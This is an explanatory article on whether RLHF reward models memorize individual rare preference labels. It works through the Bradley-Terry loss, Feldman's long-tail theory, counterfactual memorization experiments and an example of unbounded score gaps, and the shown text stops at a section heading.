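# Do reward models memorize individual rare preference labels, and does it matter?

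## How a reward model learns from preference labels, and what it means to memorize one

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number estimating how much people would like the answer. Developers of chat assistants build reward models for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that trains a language model on human judgments. People can usually pick the better of two answers, even though no one can write a formula for a clear explanation or a kind reply. Developers therefore collect these choices, fit a reward model to them, and then train the language model to write answers that score highly.

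A reward model has thousands of preference labels to learn from for common kinds of prompt, but it may have only one, from one person, for a rare kind. Training might extract something general from that label, leave hardly any trace of it, or store it as an isolated fact. Telling these outcomes apart requires some knowledge of how the training works, which takes only a little mathematics to explain.

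### From a comparison to a score

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good example answers. They then sample two answers from it for each prompt, and a person called an annotator chooses the better one. The prompt and its two answers are a preference pair, and the record of the annotator's choice is a preference label.

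Suppose one prompt in the data is a request for help with a letter declining an inheritance, and no other prompt resembles it. The annotator picks answer A, which is brief and plain, over answer B, which is long and warm.

A preference label records only part of the annotator's judgment. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, describes interfaces with a five-point scale running from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale in early work at Anthropic that allowed no ties. Developers generally reduce these scales to a binary choice before training, so a slight preference and a strong one produce the same label. The chosen answer also only has to be better than the other one shown, so both can be wrong.

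To turn choices into scores, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a rule from 1952 for paired comparisons. If the reward model gives the answers scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}.$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 100 to both changes nothing. A preference label therefore gives information about how good A is relative to B, but not about how good either is on its own.

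The reward model itself is usually a language model with one extra layer that outputs a number at the end of the answer, as Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of an accompanying course, explains. Training adjusts its parameters to make the recorded choices probable. With $d$ for the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's score, the loss on one pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(d).$$

At the start of training, the reward model might score the two inheritance letters equally, so $d$ is 0 and the predicted probability of the annotator's choice is 0.5. If training raises A's score two points above B's, that probability rises to about 0.88.

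How hard does the label push along the way? The gradient of the loss, which sets the direction and size of each training step, equals $(\sigma(d)-1)$ times the gradient of the score difference, in the derivation that Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, give. The first factor is the prediction error, and it shrinks as the model comes to fit the label:

| Score difference $d$ | Predicted probability of the label | Loss | Size of the error factor |
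|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The error factor never quite reaches zero, so repeated passes over the same pair would keep widening the score gap, by less each time. According to Lambert, developers typically make only one pass through the preference data to avoid overfitting. Xie and colleagues found that, among pairs with nearly the same score difference, the gradient also grew with the distance between the model's internal representations of the two answers. A pair of letters that differ in one decisive clause may therefore change the model less than a pair with nothing in common, even when the model's error on both pairs is the same.

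A reward model does not necessarily fit every label it trains on. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same public Anthropic dataset, shuffling the order each time, and averaged the models' scores for every training pair. On about a quarter of the pairs, the rejected answer had a higher average score than the chosen one. For one pair about how to study efficiently for a test, the rejected answer led by 5.86 points. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, a gap that size gives the recorded choice a probability of about 0.3%.

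### From scores to a policy

After training the reward model, developers use it to train the policy, the language model that produces the answers. The simplest methods sample many answers and keep the one with the highest score, either to show to the user or to use as a new training example. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy directly to raise the average score of its answers.

Pushed without limit, this would drive the policy towards strange text that happens to score well, far from anything annotators ever compared. So developers subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of how much more probable each answer has become. For a prompt $x$, a starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and a reward $r$, the best possible policy under this penalty is

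$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

That is, take the starting probability of each answer $y$, multiply it by the exponential of the scaled reward, and divide by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a short proof that no other policy does as well. For any policy $q$, some rearranging shows that

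$$\mathbb{E}_q[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The left side is the quantity that training is meant to maximise. On the right, the first term does not depend on $q$, and the second is a penalty that vanishes only when $q$ equals $\pi^*$. Physicists knew the expression for $\pi^*$ as the Boltzmann distribution long before chatbots existed.

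Suppose the two inheritance letters are the only possible answers, and the starting model writes the brief one 10% of the time. With β = 1, a two-point lead for the brief letter multiplies its odds by $e^2$, about 7.4, and raises its share to 45%. With β = 0.5 the share is 86%, and with β = 0.2 it is above 99.9%. If one annotator's pick produced that lead, then that pick has decided what the assistant writes on this prompt. These figures describe the ideal optimum, though. Real training runs only approximate it, and they may never sample this prompt.

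### What counts as memorizing a label

In ordinary speech, to memorize something is to be able to repeat it. The definition that matters here is about cause instead. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, compares two models, one from training on a whole dataset and one from training on the same dataset minus a single example. The memorization of that example's label is

$$\text{mem} = P(\text{correct label} \mid \text{example in training}) - P(\text{correct label} \mid \text{example left out}),$$

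where the probabilities run over the randomness of training and "correct" just means "as recorded in the dataset". Feldman suggests counting a label as memorized when the difference exceeds some fixed constant such as 0.5.

Retraining a model once for every example would take far too much compute. In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) instead trained 400 language models, each on a random quarter of a text collection. For each document, they compared the average performance of models trained with it and models trained without it, and called the difference counterfactual memorization. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) applied this measure to preference pairs in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, using the Bradley–Terry probability of the annotator's choice as performance. If reward models trained with the inheritance pair give the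 annotator's choice an average probability of 0.88, and those trained without it give 0.30, the counterfactual memorization is 0.58.

The memorization score measures only a change, as Verhoeven and colleagues point out. A pair that goes from 0.95 to 0.99 gets the same 0.04 as a pair that goes from 0.06 to 0.10, although the model still ranks the second pair incorrectly. Zhang and colleagues found that their hardest documents had low scores because even the models trained on them had not learned them. The quarter of pairs that Wang and colleagues' models ranked backwards could include many such cases.

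It is easy to confuse label memorization with three other things.

Low training loss on a preference pair doesn't by itself show that a reward model memorized the label. Wang and colleagues' dataset contains a request for a singer's home address. The annotator preferred the refusal, and the ten reward models scored it an average of 9.16 points higher than the other response, a gap at which the loss is practically zero. But a reward model trained on many other refusals would probably have ranked this pair correctly without training on it, in which case it didn't need to memorize the label.

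Overfitting, in the usual sense of doing better on training data than on new data, is closer to memorization. Feldman shows that the expected gap between training and test accuracy equals the expected memorization averaged over all the examples. Because this is an average, a small gap can occur even when a few rare labels are completely memorized. For example, a gap of ten percentage points could mean that every label has a memorization of 0.1, or that a tenth of the labels have a memorization of 1 and the rest have none.

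*The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, defines verbatim memorization as exact reproduction of training text and notes that it often comes from many copies of the same passage. A standard reward model cannot memorize in this sense because it outputs a number, not text. Even in a language model, text that counts as memorized by this kind of measure can have low counterfactual memorization. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of "Good morning", which a language model completes easily and a recall-based measure would count as memorized. Deleting one of the phrase's many occurrences from the training data would change almost nothing, so its counterfactual memorization is close to zero. Zhang and colleagues found that documents with more duplicates had lower counterfactual memorization scores.

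### Three senses of "rare"

People use "rare label" for at least three situations, and they put a reward model in rather different positions.

The inheritance letter is a rare kind of prompt, with few or no similar examples in the training data. Without this label, the reward model must rely on general patterns, such as scoring longer answers higher. It needs to memorize the label only if those patterns give the wrong result.

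A label can also be rare because it records an unusual judgment on a common prompt. Suppose thousands of people ask for study tips, and most annotators prefer the detailed answer but one prefers the curt one. A reward model trained without that one label would give it a low probability, because nearly all the similar pairs favor the detailed answer. Memorizing the label could therefore raise its probability a lot, but the similar pairs make this harder because training on them pushes the scores back toward the detailed answer.

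An annotator may also be unlike the others, for example by consistently marking down answers that contain disclaimers. Each of this person's labels helps to predict the rest, so a model trained without one of them can still learn the pattern from the others. Memorization of any single label can therefore look small even when the person's labels together have a considerable effect on the model. Verhoeven and colleagues held out all of a user's pairs together for this reason, so their score for each pair reflects the loss of everything else the model could have learned from that user, as well as the loss of the pair itself. A standard reward model receives no name or identifier, so it can only distinguish such a person by the prompts they write and the answers they favour.

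### What a memorized label may contain

Suppose the reward model did memorize the preference for the brief inheritance letter. Several quite different histories could lie behind that one record.

- **A correct label on an unusual case.** A letter giving up a legal claim should be short and unambiguous, and most people would agree after thinking about it. The usual preference for warmth misleads here.
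- **A minority value.** In the annotator's family or culture, effusive letters about money are in poor taste. Other annotators would sincerely choose the warm letter, and would still choose it after reflection.
- **A slip.** The annotator was tired, misread the prompt or clicked the wrong button.
- **An accident of how the data were collected.** Perhaps the brief letter came from a different language model, one whose style this group of annotators had tended to favour. Verhoeven and colleagues report that reward models memorize traces of which model wrote an answer and of which recruitment wave an annotator joined in.

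The loss function receives only a pair and a binary choice, so the gradient is the same for all four, whatever the reason for the choice. This is a practical problem because annotators often disagree. Wang and colleagues cite agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and their crowd workers, and about 73% among OpenAI's labelers. Those rates do not distinguish mistakes from differences in values. Lambert's *Lecture 8* lists whether disagreement is noise or signal as an open question about preference data.

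A memorization score also does not separate mislabelled examples from useful rare ones. *SoK* (2023), a review of memorization in machine learning, discusses self-influence, the effect of a training example on the model's performance on that same example. Both kinds of example have high self-influence, but only the useful ones improve predictions on some other example.

### Does it happen, and does it matter?

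We can test whether a reward model memorizes an individual rare label by removing the label, retraining, and checking whether the prediction on that pair changes. Memorization matters if it also affects the scores the model gives to new answers to new prompts, or the behaviour of the policy that learns from those scores.

Even if reward models do memorize individual rare labels, it may or may not matter, partly because of the four histories above. If brevity is right for letters of this kind, a reward model that memorized the label may score the next such letter better, and Feldman proves that under some conditions a learner cannot reach the best accuracy without memorizing. If the label was a mistake, memorizing it makes the next score worse. The reward model could also rank these two letters as the annotator did and score every other letter exactly as before, in which case the policy would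 change only on a prompt that perhaps no user will ever type again.

A reward model can learn an unwanted preference without memorizing any individual label. If thousands of annotators each lean slightly towards longer answers, the model can learn to reward length. Deleting any single label would make no visible difference, and an assistant trained with that reward model would still give rambling answers.

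## Why a learner may have to memorize rare labels: the long-tail theory and its tests on images and text

The image classifiers that did best on standard tests in the 2010s often fitted 95–100% of their training labels while getting only 50–80% of new images right. They could only do that by memorizing many labels, some of them wrong. Machine-learning courses usually teach that memorization is the opposite of generalization, and that a good training method leaves atypical or mislabelled examples unfitted because fitting them makes the model more complicated and no more accurate. Feldman proposed the long-tail theory to explain why the best classifiers memorize. According to the theory, a learner that doesn't memorize loses accuracy when rare kinds of case make up a large share of the data.

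### Rare cases of unknown frequency

Feldman models the data as a mixture of subpopulations, groups of cases so alike that learning the label of one helps predict the labels of the others. Photographs of birds, for example, divide into groups by species, viewpoint and background. A few of these groups are common and many are rare, and the rare ones form the long tail.

In the simplest version of the model, each subpopulation is a single item that can recur. Each item has a frequency, the probability that the next case will be that item, which is drawn at random from a list. The learner may be given the list, but not which item has which frequency. It receives *n* labelled cases and must then predict the labels of new ones. Among those *n* cases, some items appear hundreds of times, some never appear, and many, called singletons, appear exactly once.

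The value of learning a singleton's label depends on how often the item will come back, and a single appearance is poor evidence of that. One of Feldman's examples, translated here into prompts, has items of two frequencies. Half of all prompts belong to 500 kinds that each come up once in a thousand prompts, and the other half belong to 500,000 kinds that each come up once in a million. A training set of 1,000 pairs will contain, on average, about 184 singletons from the more frequent kinds and about 500 from the rarer ones. Learning the labels of those 184 helps with 18% of future prompts, while learning the labels of the 500 helps with 0.05%.

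Each of the 684 appears only once in the training data, so a learner that lacks their true frequencies can't tell the 184 useful ones from the rest. It has to learn all 684 labels to get the useful ones.

### What an unfitted label costs

Feldman's main theorem puts a price on every singleton that the learner leaves unfitted, meaning that the trained model's prediction differs from the label in the data:

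$$\text{error} \;\ge\; \text{lowest achievable error} \;+\; \tau_1 \times (\text{expected number of unfitted singletons}).$$

The lowest achievable error is not zero. It belongs to the best learner that is equally ignorant of the frequencies. The price $\tau_1$ is the expected frequency of an item that has appeared once:

$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha^2 (1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha (1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}.$$

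An item with frequency α appears exactly once among *n* cases with probability $n\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$, so the ratio is an average of α, weighted towards the frequencies that produce the most singletons.

The proof relies on the fact that labels in this model give no information about the frequencies, so every singleton has the same expected frequency given the data, $\tau_1$. A learner that mispredicts a singleton whose correct label it has seen will be wrong every time that item returns, which adds $\tau_1$ to its expected error. The best learner avoids this error by repeating every label in the data, and it makes its best guess about items it has not seen. The full theorem has similar terms for items that appear twice, three times and so on.

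Suppose there are 50,000 items and 50,000 training cases, and item frequencies follow Zipf's law: the second most common item is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the training cases, roughly 8,500, are then singletons, and each one the learner fails to fit adds about 0.47/*n* to its error rate, where *n* is the number of training cases. If there are ten possible labels and the learner guesses on singletons, it gets nine in ten wrong. This adds 0.47 × 0.17 × 0.9, or about 7 percentage points, to a lowest achievable error of about 15%. With two possible labels, as in a preference pair, it guesses wrong half the time, which adds about 4 points to a lowest achievable error of 8.5%.

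The 0.47/*n* figure is an average over singletons whose underlying frequencies vary widely. By the same arithmetic, only about a ninth of singletons come from items with a frequency above 1/*n*, while more than a third come from items with a frequency below 1/(5*n*). At *n* = 50,000, failing to memorize a single label adds, on average, only about one error in 100,000 predictions. The theorem therefore justifies memorizing rare labels in general, because the benefit adds up over thousands of them, but it gives hardly any reason to care about a particular one.

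How much accuracy a learner loses by not fitting singletons also depends on the shape of the tail. If the two-frequency example had no one-in-a-thousand kinds, so that every prompt came from a one-in-a-million kind, nearly all the training data would be singletons. Yet a learner that fitted none of them would lose at most a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy. Feldman proves more generally that the lost accuracy becomes negligible if no items have a frequency anywhere near 1/*n*. Fitting singletons therefore improves accuracy substantially only if the tail contains cases that are rare but likely enough to recur.

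Limiting memorization hurts small groups more. In another of Feldman's calculations, with ten labels and 5,000 subpopulations, capping every label's memorization at 0.5 lowers accuracy by about 1.5 points when there are 50,000 training cases and by 3.5 points when there are only 10,000. If a single dataset combines two groups of those sizes, a uniform limit therefore does more than twice as much damage to the smaller group. For a reward model, the smaller group could be speakers of a less common language or users who ask about an unusual area of law.

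All of this is about fitting a label, which a learner can sometimes do without memorizing it. The theorem supports memorizing a label only when the rest of the data leave that label uncertain.

### When the label may be wrong

The analysis so far applies to correct labels. For noisy data, Feldman multiplies the error added by not fitting a label by a confidence margin. This margin is the probability that the observed label is right minus the probability of the most likely alternative, both given everything else in the data. If an alternative is more likely than the observed label, he sets the margin to zero. The margin does not measure how strongly an annotator prefers an answer. The published formula has a minimum where the proof needs a maximum, but the intention is clear.

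A good learner will therefore fit some wrong labels. If the observed label on a singleton is still the best guess, the learner should fit it, even though some of these labels will be wrong. In a well-populated subpopulation, neighbouring cases reveal the correct label, so memorizing a wrong one can only hurt accuracy.

Feldman does not discuss preference data, so this calculation is only an illustration. Suppose a preference label is right 73% of the time, using the agreement rate among OpenAI's labelers as a rough substitute for accuracy. If nothing else is known about the pair, the confidence margin is 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46. In the Zipf example with two labels, the loss from guessing on singletons then falls from 4 points to about 1.8.

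Now return to the inheritance letter, where the annotator picked the brief answer. Suppose that thousands of other pairs, in which people preferred warmth, make an ideal learner 80% sure that the warm letter is better. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the brief letter really is better, given the label, is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.73}{0.2 \times 0.73 + 0.8 \times 0.27} \approx 0.40.$$

The label is more likely wrong than right, and the learner should not fit it.

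When there are two answers to rank, a lone contrary label is worth fitting only if its reliability exceeds the strength of the evidence against it. If the other data already favour the chosen answer, the model will probably rank the pair correctly without memorizing the label. So with labels that are right 73% of the time, memorization improves the ranking only where the other data favour the rejected answer with a confidence between 50% and 73%, which is a fairly narrow range.

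The band is sensitive to the assumed reliability, and agreement between annotators is not the same as accuracy. Two annotators who are each right 84% of the time, and who err independently, agree only 73% of the time. If labels are 73% reliable, the contrary label on the inheritance letter has a 40% chance of being right. If they are 84% reliable, the chance is 57%, and the learner should fit the label. A second opinion matters as much, since at 73% reliability the chance rises from 40% to about 65% if another annotator independently picks the brief letter too.

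This calculation assumes that the 80% comes from an ideal learner that weighs all the evidence correctly. A real reward model might assign 80% probability to the warm letter only because it has learned to reward length, and then its confidence would be no reason to distrust the annotator.

### The search for memorized images that help

Feldman's theory assumes a hypothetical process for generating data, so researchers can't test it directly. But if the theory is right, they should be able to find training examples whose labels the model memorizes and whose removal makes the model fail on a few similar test examples without affecting the others.

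Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the long-tail theory on three standard image collections. They trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the training images, and scored each image for memorization by comparing how networks trained with and without it performed on that image. Zhang and colleagues later scored documents in a similar way. Comparing the same two groups of networks on a test image shows how much the training image influences performance on that test image.

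The researchers trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs. About 32% of the images had memorization scores of at least 0.3. The high-scoring images they looked at were a mixture of unusual but correctly labelled pictures, ambiguous ones and plain errors. Removing the 32% lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by about 2.6.

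That is a modest difference, and it doesn't show why the memorized images were more useful. Hard examples might improve a network's general representation of a class without any special connection to a rare subpopulation. Feldman and Zhang found better evidence in individual pairs of images. In 1,641 pairs on ImageNet, a memorized training image raised accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. The pairs involved 1,462 test images, about 2.9% of the test set, and 1,298 of those were paired with only one training image.

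They tested the effect on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes, by retraining without the training images from the 1,015 pairs they had found there. Test accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. On the 888 test images in the pairs, it fell from 72% to 45%, which accounted for nearly the whole loss. As the theory predicts, the removed images had improved accuracy on the test images they resembled and on little else.

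Almost all of the strongest influences, those above 0.4, were between near-duplicates or photographs from the same session, which are artefacts of how people assembled the collections. But more than 80% of the influences were weaker than that, and most of those pairs showed similar subjects in separate photographs.

Roughly 400,000 ImageNet images had high memorization scores, but the experiment found only 1,641 pairs, so fewer than one in 200 of those images detectably helped with a test image. A low share would be expected even if the theory were exactly right, because the training set is about 25 times larger than the test set and most rare training images would have no counterpart there. The experiment therefore shows a benefit for a small minority of memorized labels and does not settle whether memorizing the others is useful.

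Feldman and Zhang also tried a faster way to measure memorization. They trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, kept its internal features fixed, and retrained only the last layer on random subsets. This was 720 times faster than retraining the whole network, but it found only 38 images with memorization scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099. The fixed features came from a network that had trained on every image, so they already placed odd images close to others of their class, and a new last layer could classify those images without training on them. Retraining only a reward model's scoring layer could miss memorization for the same reason.

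### The same test on text

*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (Zheng and Jiang, 2022) used three text tasks, which are somewhat closer to preference pairs than photographs are. The tasks were judging whether a film review is positive, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and sorting questions by topic. Zheng and Jiang fine-tuned the last two layers of DistilBERT, a small language model already trained on a large body of text.

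Zheng and Jiang measured memorization by self-influence, using influence functions, which estimate the effect of reweighting an example without retraining. This method is weaker than Feldman and Zhang's. *SoK* reports that such estimates often agree poorly with the effect of actually removing examples in deep networks, and recommends retraining where there is enough computing power. Zheng and Jiang did check their scores on images, and found the same removal pattern as Feldman and Zhang.

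On the film reviews, removing the 30% of examples with the highest memorization scores lowered accuracy by 1.44 points, while removing a random 30% lowered it by 0.70. The other two tasks showed the same pattern. So memorized examples helped more than random ones even for a model that had already learned a lot about language, although the drops in accuracy were small. These experiments removed examples in bulk, so they can't show whether a memorized review helped with one or two similar reviews or with reviews in general.

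Positive phrases made up 23% of the phrases in an average negative review, but 36% in the most heavily memorized tenth. One of these reviews credits a film with "tremendous promise" before harshly criticizing it. The words that contributed most to the memorization score often suggested the wrong label. A preference for a short letter in a dataset where people mostly reward long answers seems to be the same kind of example.

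In the sentence task, the highest-scoring example labelled as following was that a man playing a keyboard is playing the piano. The words "keyboard" and "piano" appear together only twice in the training data. People might disagree about whether this example is a valid rare case or a labelling mistake.

### Results that cut against the theory

If memorization helps a network, suppressing it should hurt performance. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Becker, Konrad and colleagues, 2026) tests this by giving every training image an extra, random label and training a small predictor to recover it from the network's internal features. Random labels follow no pattern, so the predictor can succeed only if the features distinguish individual images. On ImageNet, it recovered about 70% of the labels by the end of training. The researchers then added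 a penalty that pushed the network towards features from which the predictor could not recover the labels.

The penalty raised test accuracy on ImageNet by 1.5 points, to 68.5%, but lowered it on CIFAR-100. Becker and colleagues suggest that the amount of data explains the difference. A network that cannot memorize has to learn features that the images in a class share, and those features are more likely to be accidental when the class has few images. In further experiments that fit this account, the penalty stopped helping when they cut ImageNet down to a small fraction, and helped considerably when they added wrong labels. On a version of ImageNet with very few images for some classes, networks trained with the penalty could no longer recognize those classes, much as Feldman would expect.

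The ImageNet gain is still hard to reconcile with the theory. In an earlier, similar result, Arpit and colleagues reduced networks' ability to fit random labels without much harm to test accuracy. Feldman replied that nearly all of those networks still fitted their true labels almost perfectly, so they had not stopped memorizing. That reply works less well for the ImageNet result, because the penalty also lowered accuracy on the training set.

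But the result doesn't clearly refute the theory. The theorem compares a learner with the best possible one, and a real network may have other faults that the penalty corrects. The penalty, which acted on the last of twelve layers, also moved some of the memorization to earlier ones, where features in layers 2 to 6 became better at identifying individual images. When Becker and colleagues applied the penalty to all twelve layers, memorization fell throughout the network and the gain in accuracy disappeared.

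*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) raises a different concern, that memorization can interfere with the rest of training. Suppose a reward model has learned to favor longer answers, which gets most training pairs right. The pairs in which the shorter answer won are the best evidence that length is not what people care about. If the model memorizes those exceptions individually, its loss falls close to zero, leaving little training signal for learning a better rule. The model would then be highly accurate on its training data but still score new answers that are short and accurate too low.

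This doesn't contradict Feldman, since an ideal learner would find the better rule and then memorize only the labels that the rule didn't explain. But it does weaken the inference from the theorem to practice, because a model that fits the inheritance label may have learned something general about legal letters or may have just memorized the label instead.

Others object that the theory groups together examples that developers need to distinguish. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue that existing frameworks confuse valid but atypical examples with noise, although memorizing atypical examples can make a model fairer and memorizing noise can make it less reliable. Feldman would presumably reply that one appearance of an item isn't enough to tell which it is. That is true for a learner that receives only the item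 and its label, but the people who collect the data can also ask a second annotator or compare how separately trained models treat the example. Li and colleagues describe tests by Carlini and colleagues in which predictions were more consistent across models for valid rare examples than for outliers.

### Do the assumptions fit reward models?

Unlike the learner in Feldman's theory, a reward model starts from a pretrained language model. That model has probably been trained on many letters that give up legal claims, and may predict that they should be short before it sees any preference labels. It would then fit the inheritance label without memorizing it. Zheng and Jiang's results suggest that pretraining does not entirely remove the benefit of memorization, but their DistilBERT model has only six layers, and a modern model should already predict more of the labels. On the other hand, some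 preference labels depend on taste, a company's instructions or an annotator's upbringing, and training on more text may not help a model predict those. Pretraining probably shrinks the set of labels worth memorizing, but we would need experiments to find out by how much.

Memorizing a label is useful only if it also changes predictions on other cases. In the full version of the theory, a subpopulation contains many different cases, so Feldman multiplies the error added by an unfitted singleton by a number between 0 and 1. This number measures how closely the model's prediction on the training case matches its predictions on the rest of the subpopulation. At 0, the learner could fit every label in the data without predicting new cases any better. Feldman proves that the number is close to 1 for some linear classifiers under suitable conditions, and argues that neural networks are likely to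 behave similarly.

Preference pairs make this harder to judge, because it isn't obvious what belongs to the same subpopulation. The annotator compared two letters that differed in length, warmth, plainness and probably much else, and one comparison does not show which difference mattered. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization* (2025) discusses a related result by Brown and colleagues, who constructed a problem in which a learner gets a single example of a group and can identify the group accurately only by storing a great deal about that example, most of it irrelevant. A reward model in a similar position might connect the annotator's choice to the letter's brevity, to a phrase in it, or to all its features together. It could then apply the preference to too few new letters, or extend it to condolence notes, where brevity is a fault.

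Researchers also disagree about what makes an example part of the tail. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026) defines tail examples by how poorly their individual details fit the general pattern of their class, not just by how rare they are. If those details are unique, memorizing them should do little to help with other examples. But *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) proposes that a model can combine rare features it has memorized to handle combinations that never occurred in training. A reward model that had memorized one label about inheritance letters and another about writing for children might then do better on a letter that explains an inheritance to a child.

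Feldman also assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the training data. This is roughly true for a reward model at first, but as the policy trains, its answers drift away from the ones that annotators compared. A label worth memorizing for the original answers could be irrelevant or misleading for the new ones.

The assumption that fits preferences worst is that every case in a subpopulation has the same true label. Suppose 60% of people would sincerely choose the brief inheritance letter and 40% would sincerely choose the warm one. One could call the majority's choice the true label and treat the minority's as noise, which gives a randomly chosen annotator's label a confidence margin of 0.2. If that annotator picked the brief letter, the theorem favours fitting the label, and the model will rank the pair as most people do. But the theorem measures only whether the ranking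 is right, so a reward model that predicts a 60% preference for the brief letter does as well as one that predicts 99%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, those predictions correspond to score gaps of about 0.4 and 4.6, and training a policy on the larger gap pushes it much harder to stop writing warm letters.

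## What the standard training loss does with a comparison seen only once

When one label is the only evidence about an answer, the standard loss puts no upper limit on the gap between the two answers' scores. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) show this in *Iterative Data Smoothing* with an example small enough to work out by hand.

### One vote and nothing against it

A prompt has three possible answers, options 1, 2 and 3, with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Annotators choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, so option 1 beats either of the others 73% of the time. The dataset contains 1,000 comparisons of option 1 with option 2 and only one comparison of option 1 with option 3. Each option has its own score, which training can set freely.

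Option 1 wins about 731 of its 1,000 comparisons with option 2. The loss on them is

$$-731\log\sigma(r_1-r_2)\;-\;269\log\sigma(r_2-r_1),$$

which is smallest when $r_1-r_2=\log(731/269)\approx 1$, the correct gap. Widening it further would lower the loss on the 731 wins but raise the loss on the 269 defeats by more.

If option 3 won the single comparison, the comparison adds the term $-\log\sigma(r_3-r_1)$ to the loss, which keeps falling towards zero as $r_3$ rises. Option 3 appears in no other comparison, so raising its score doesn't increase any other term. Fully minimising the loss therefore sends $r_1-r_3$ to minus infinity, or to plus infinity if option 1 won. This difference has the wrong sign with probability $1/(1+e)\approx 0.27$.

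The gap stays infinite as long as the votes are unanimous, which happens 61% of the time with two votes and about 4% with ten. The chance that every vote is wrong falls faster, to 7% with two votes and 2% with three.

The problem also arises with ordinary prompts. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that annotators usually compare each answer only once, so *N* answers give *N*/2 comparisons. Scoring *N* items from random comparisons alone takes at least on the order of *N* log *N* comparisons. If a reward model kept a separate score for every answer, practically every label would produce an infinite gap between the two answers' scores. To the extent that reward models avoid this, they do so by computing scores from features that many answers share.

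### What the theorem proves

Zhu and colleagues turn the example into a theorem about overfitting. For any dataset size *n* above 500, they construct a three-option problem in which, with probability at least 0.09, the fully trained scores have an expected loss on new comparisons that exceeds that of the true rewards by more than any chosen number. Each comparison in their construction involves option 3 with probability 1/*n*. The data then contain exactly one such comparison about 37% of the time, and its label is wrong in 27% of those cases.

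The theorem assumes unbounded scores, a separate score for each option, and training that reaches the minimum of the loss. It also assumes that the rare pair becomes rarer as the dataset grows. If the pair's frequency stayed fixed, a larger dataset would eventually contain enough votes on it for the scores to converge to the true rewards. Shrinking frequency seems realistic for a long tail, though, because a larger dataset also brings in new rare kinds of prompt.

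Expected loss is a poor measure of the damage when the gap is finite. Suppose *n* is 1,000 and training has wrongly put option 3 five points above option 1. The expected loss rises by only about 0.003, because the pair makes up a thousandth of all comparisons. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove more generally, in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, that the loss measures how far the predicted preferences are from the true ones, weighting each pair by how often it occurs in the data. A developer who watched only the test loss could miss that the reward model gave its highest score to a bad answer.

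### What reaches the policy

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that if the gap is infinite, the best policy gives the losing answer zero probability, however strong the penalty for drifting from the starting model. This can happen even if people prefer the winner only 80% of the time, because a handful of votes may all favor it.

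Finite gaps are more realistic. The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from any of these papers. They are calculated from the optimal policy formula given earlier, using learned scores of 1, 0 and 6 and penalty strength β. Options 1 and 2 split the rest of the starting probability evenly.

| Starting share of option 3 | β | Final share of option 3 | True reward at the start | True reward after training on correct scores | True reward after training on learned scores |
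|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 1 | 99% | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.01 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 18% | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 97% | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.02 |

In the middle row, the wrong label removes more than half of the possible gain, but the policy still improves. If the penalty is halved, the policy fails almost completely. So the harm from one bad label depends heavily on whether the starting model would ever have written the answer and on how hard the developers optimise.

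### What holds the gap down in a neural network

The example leaves out four things that can restrain a real reward model: shared parameters, early stopping, weight decay and limits on the scores.

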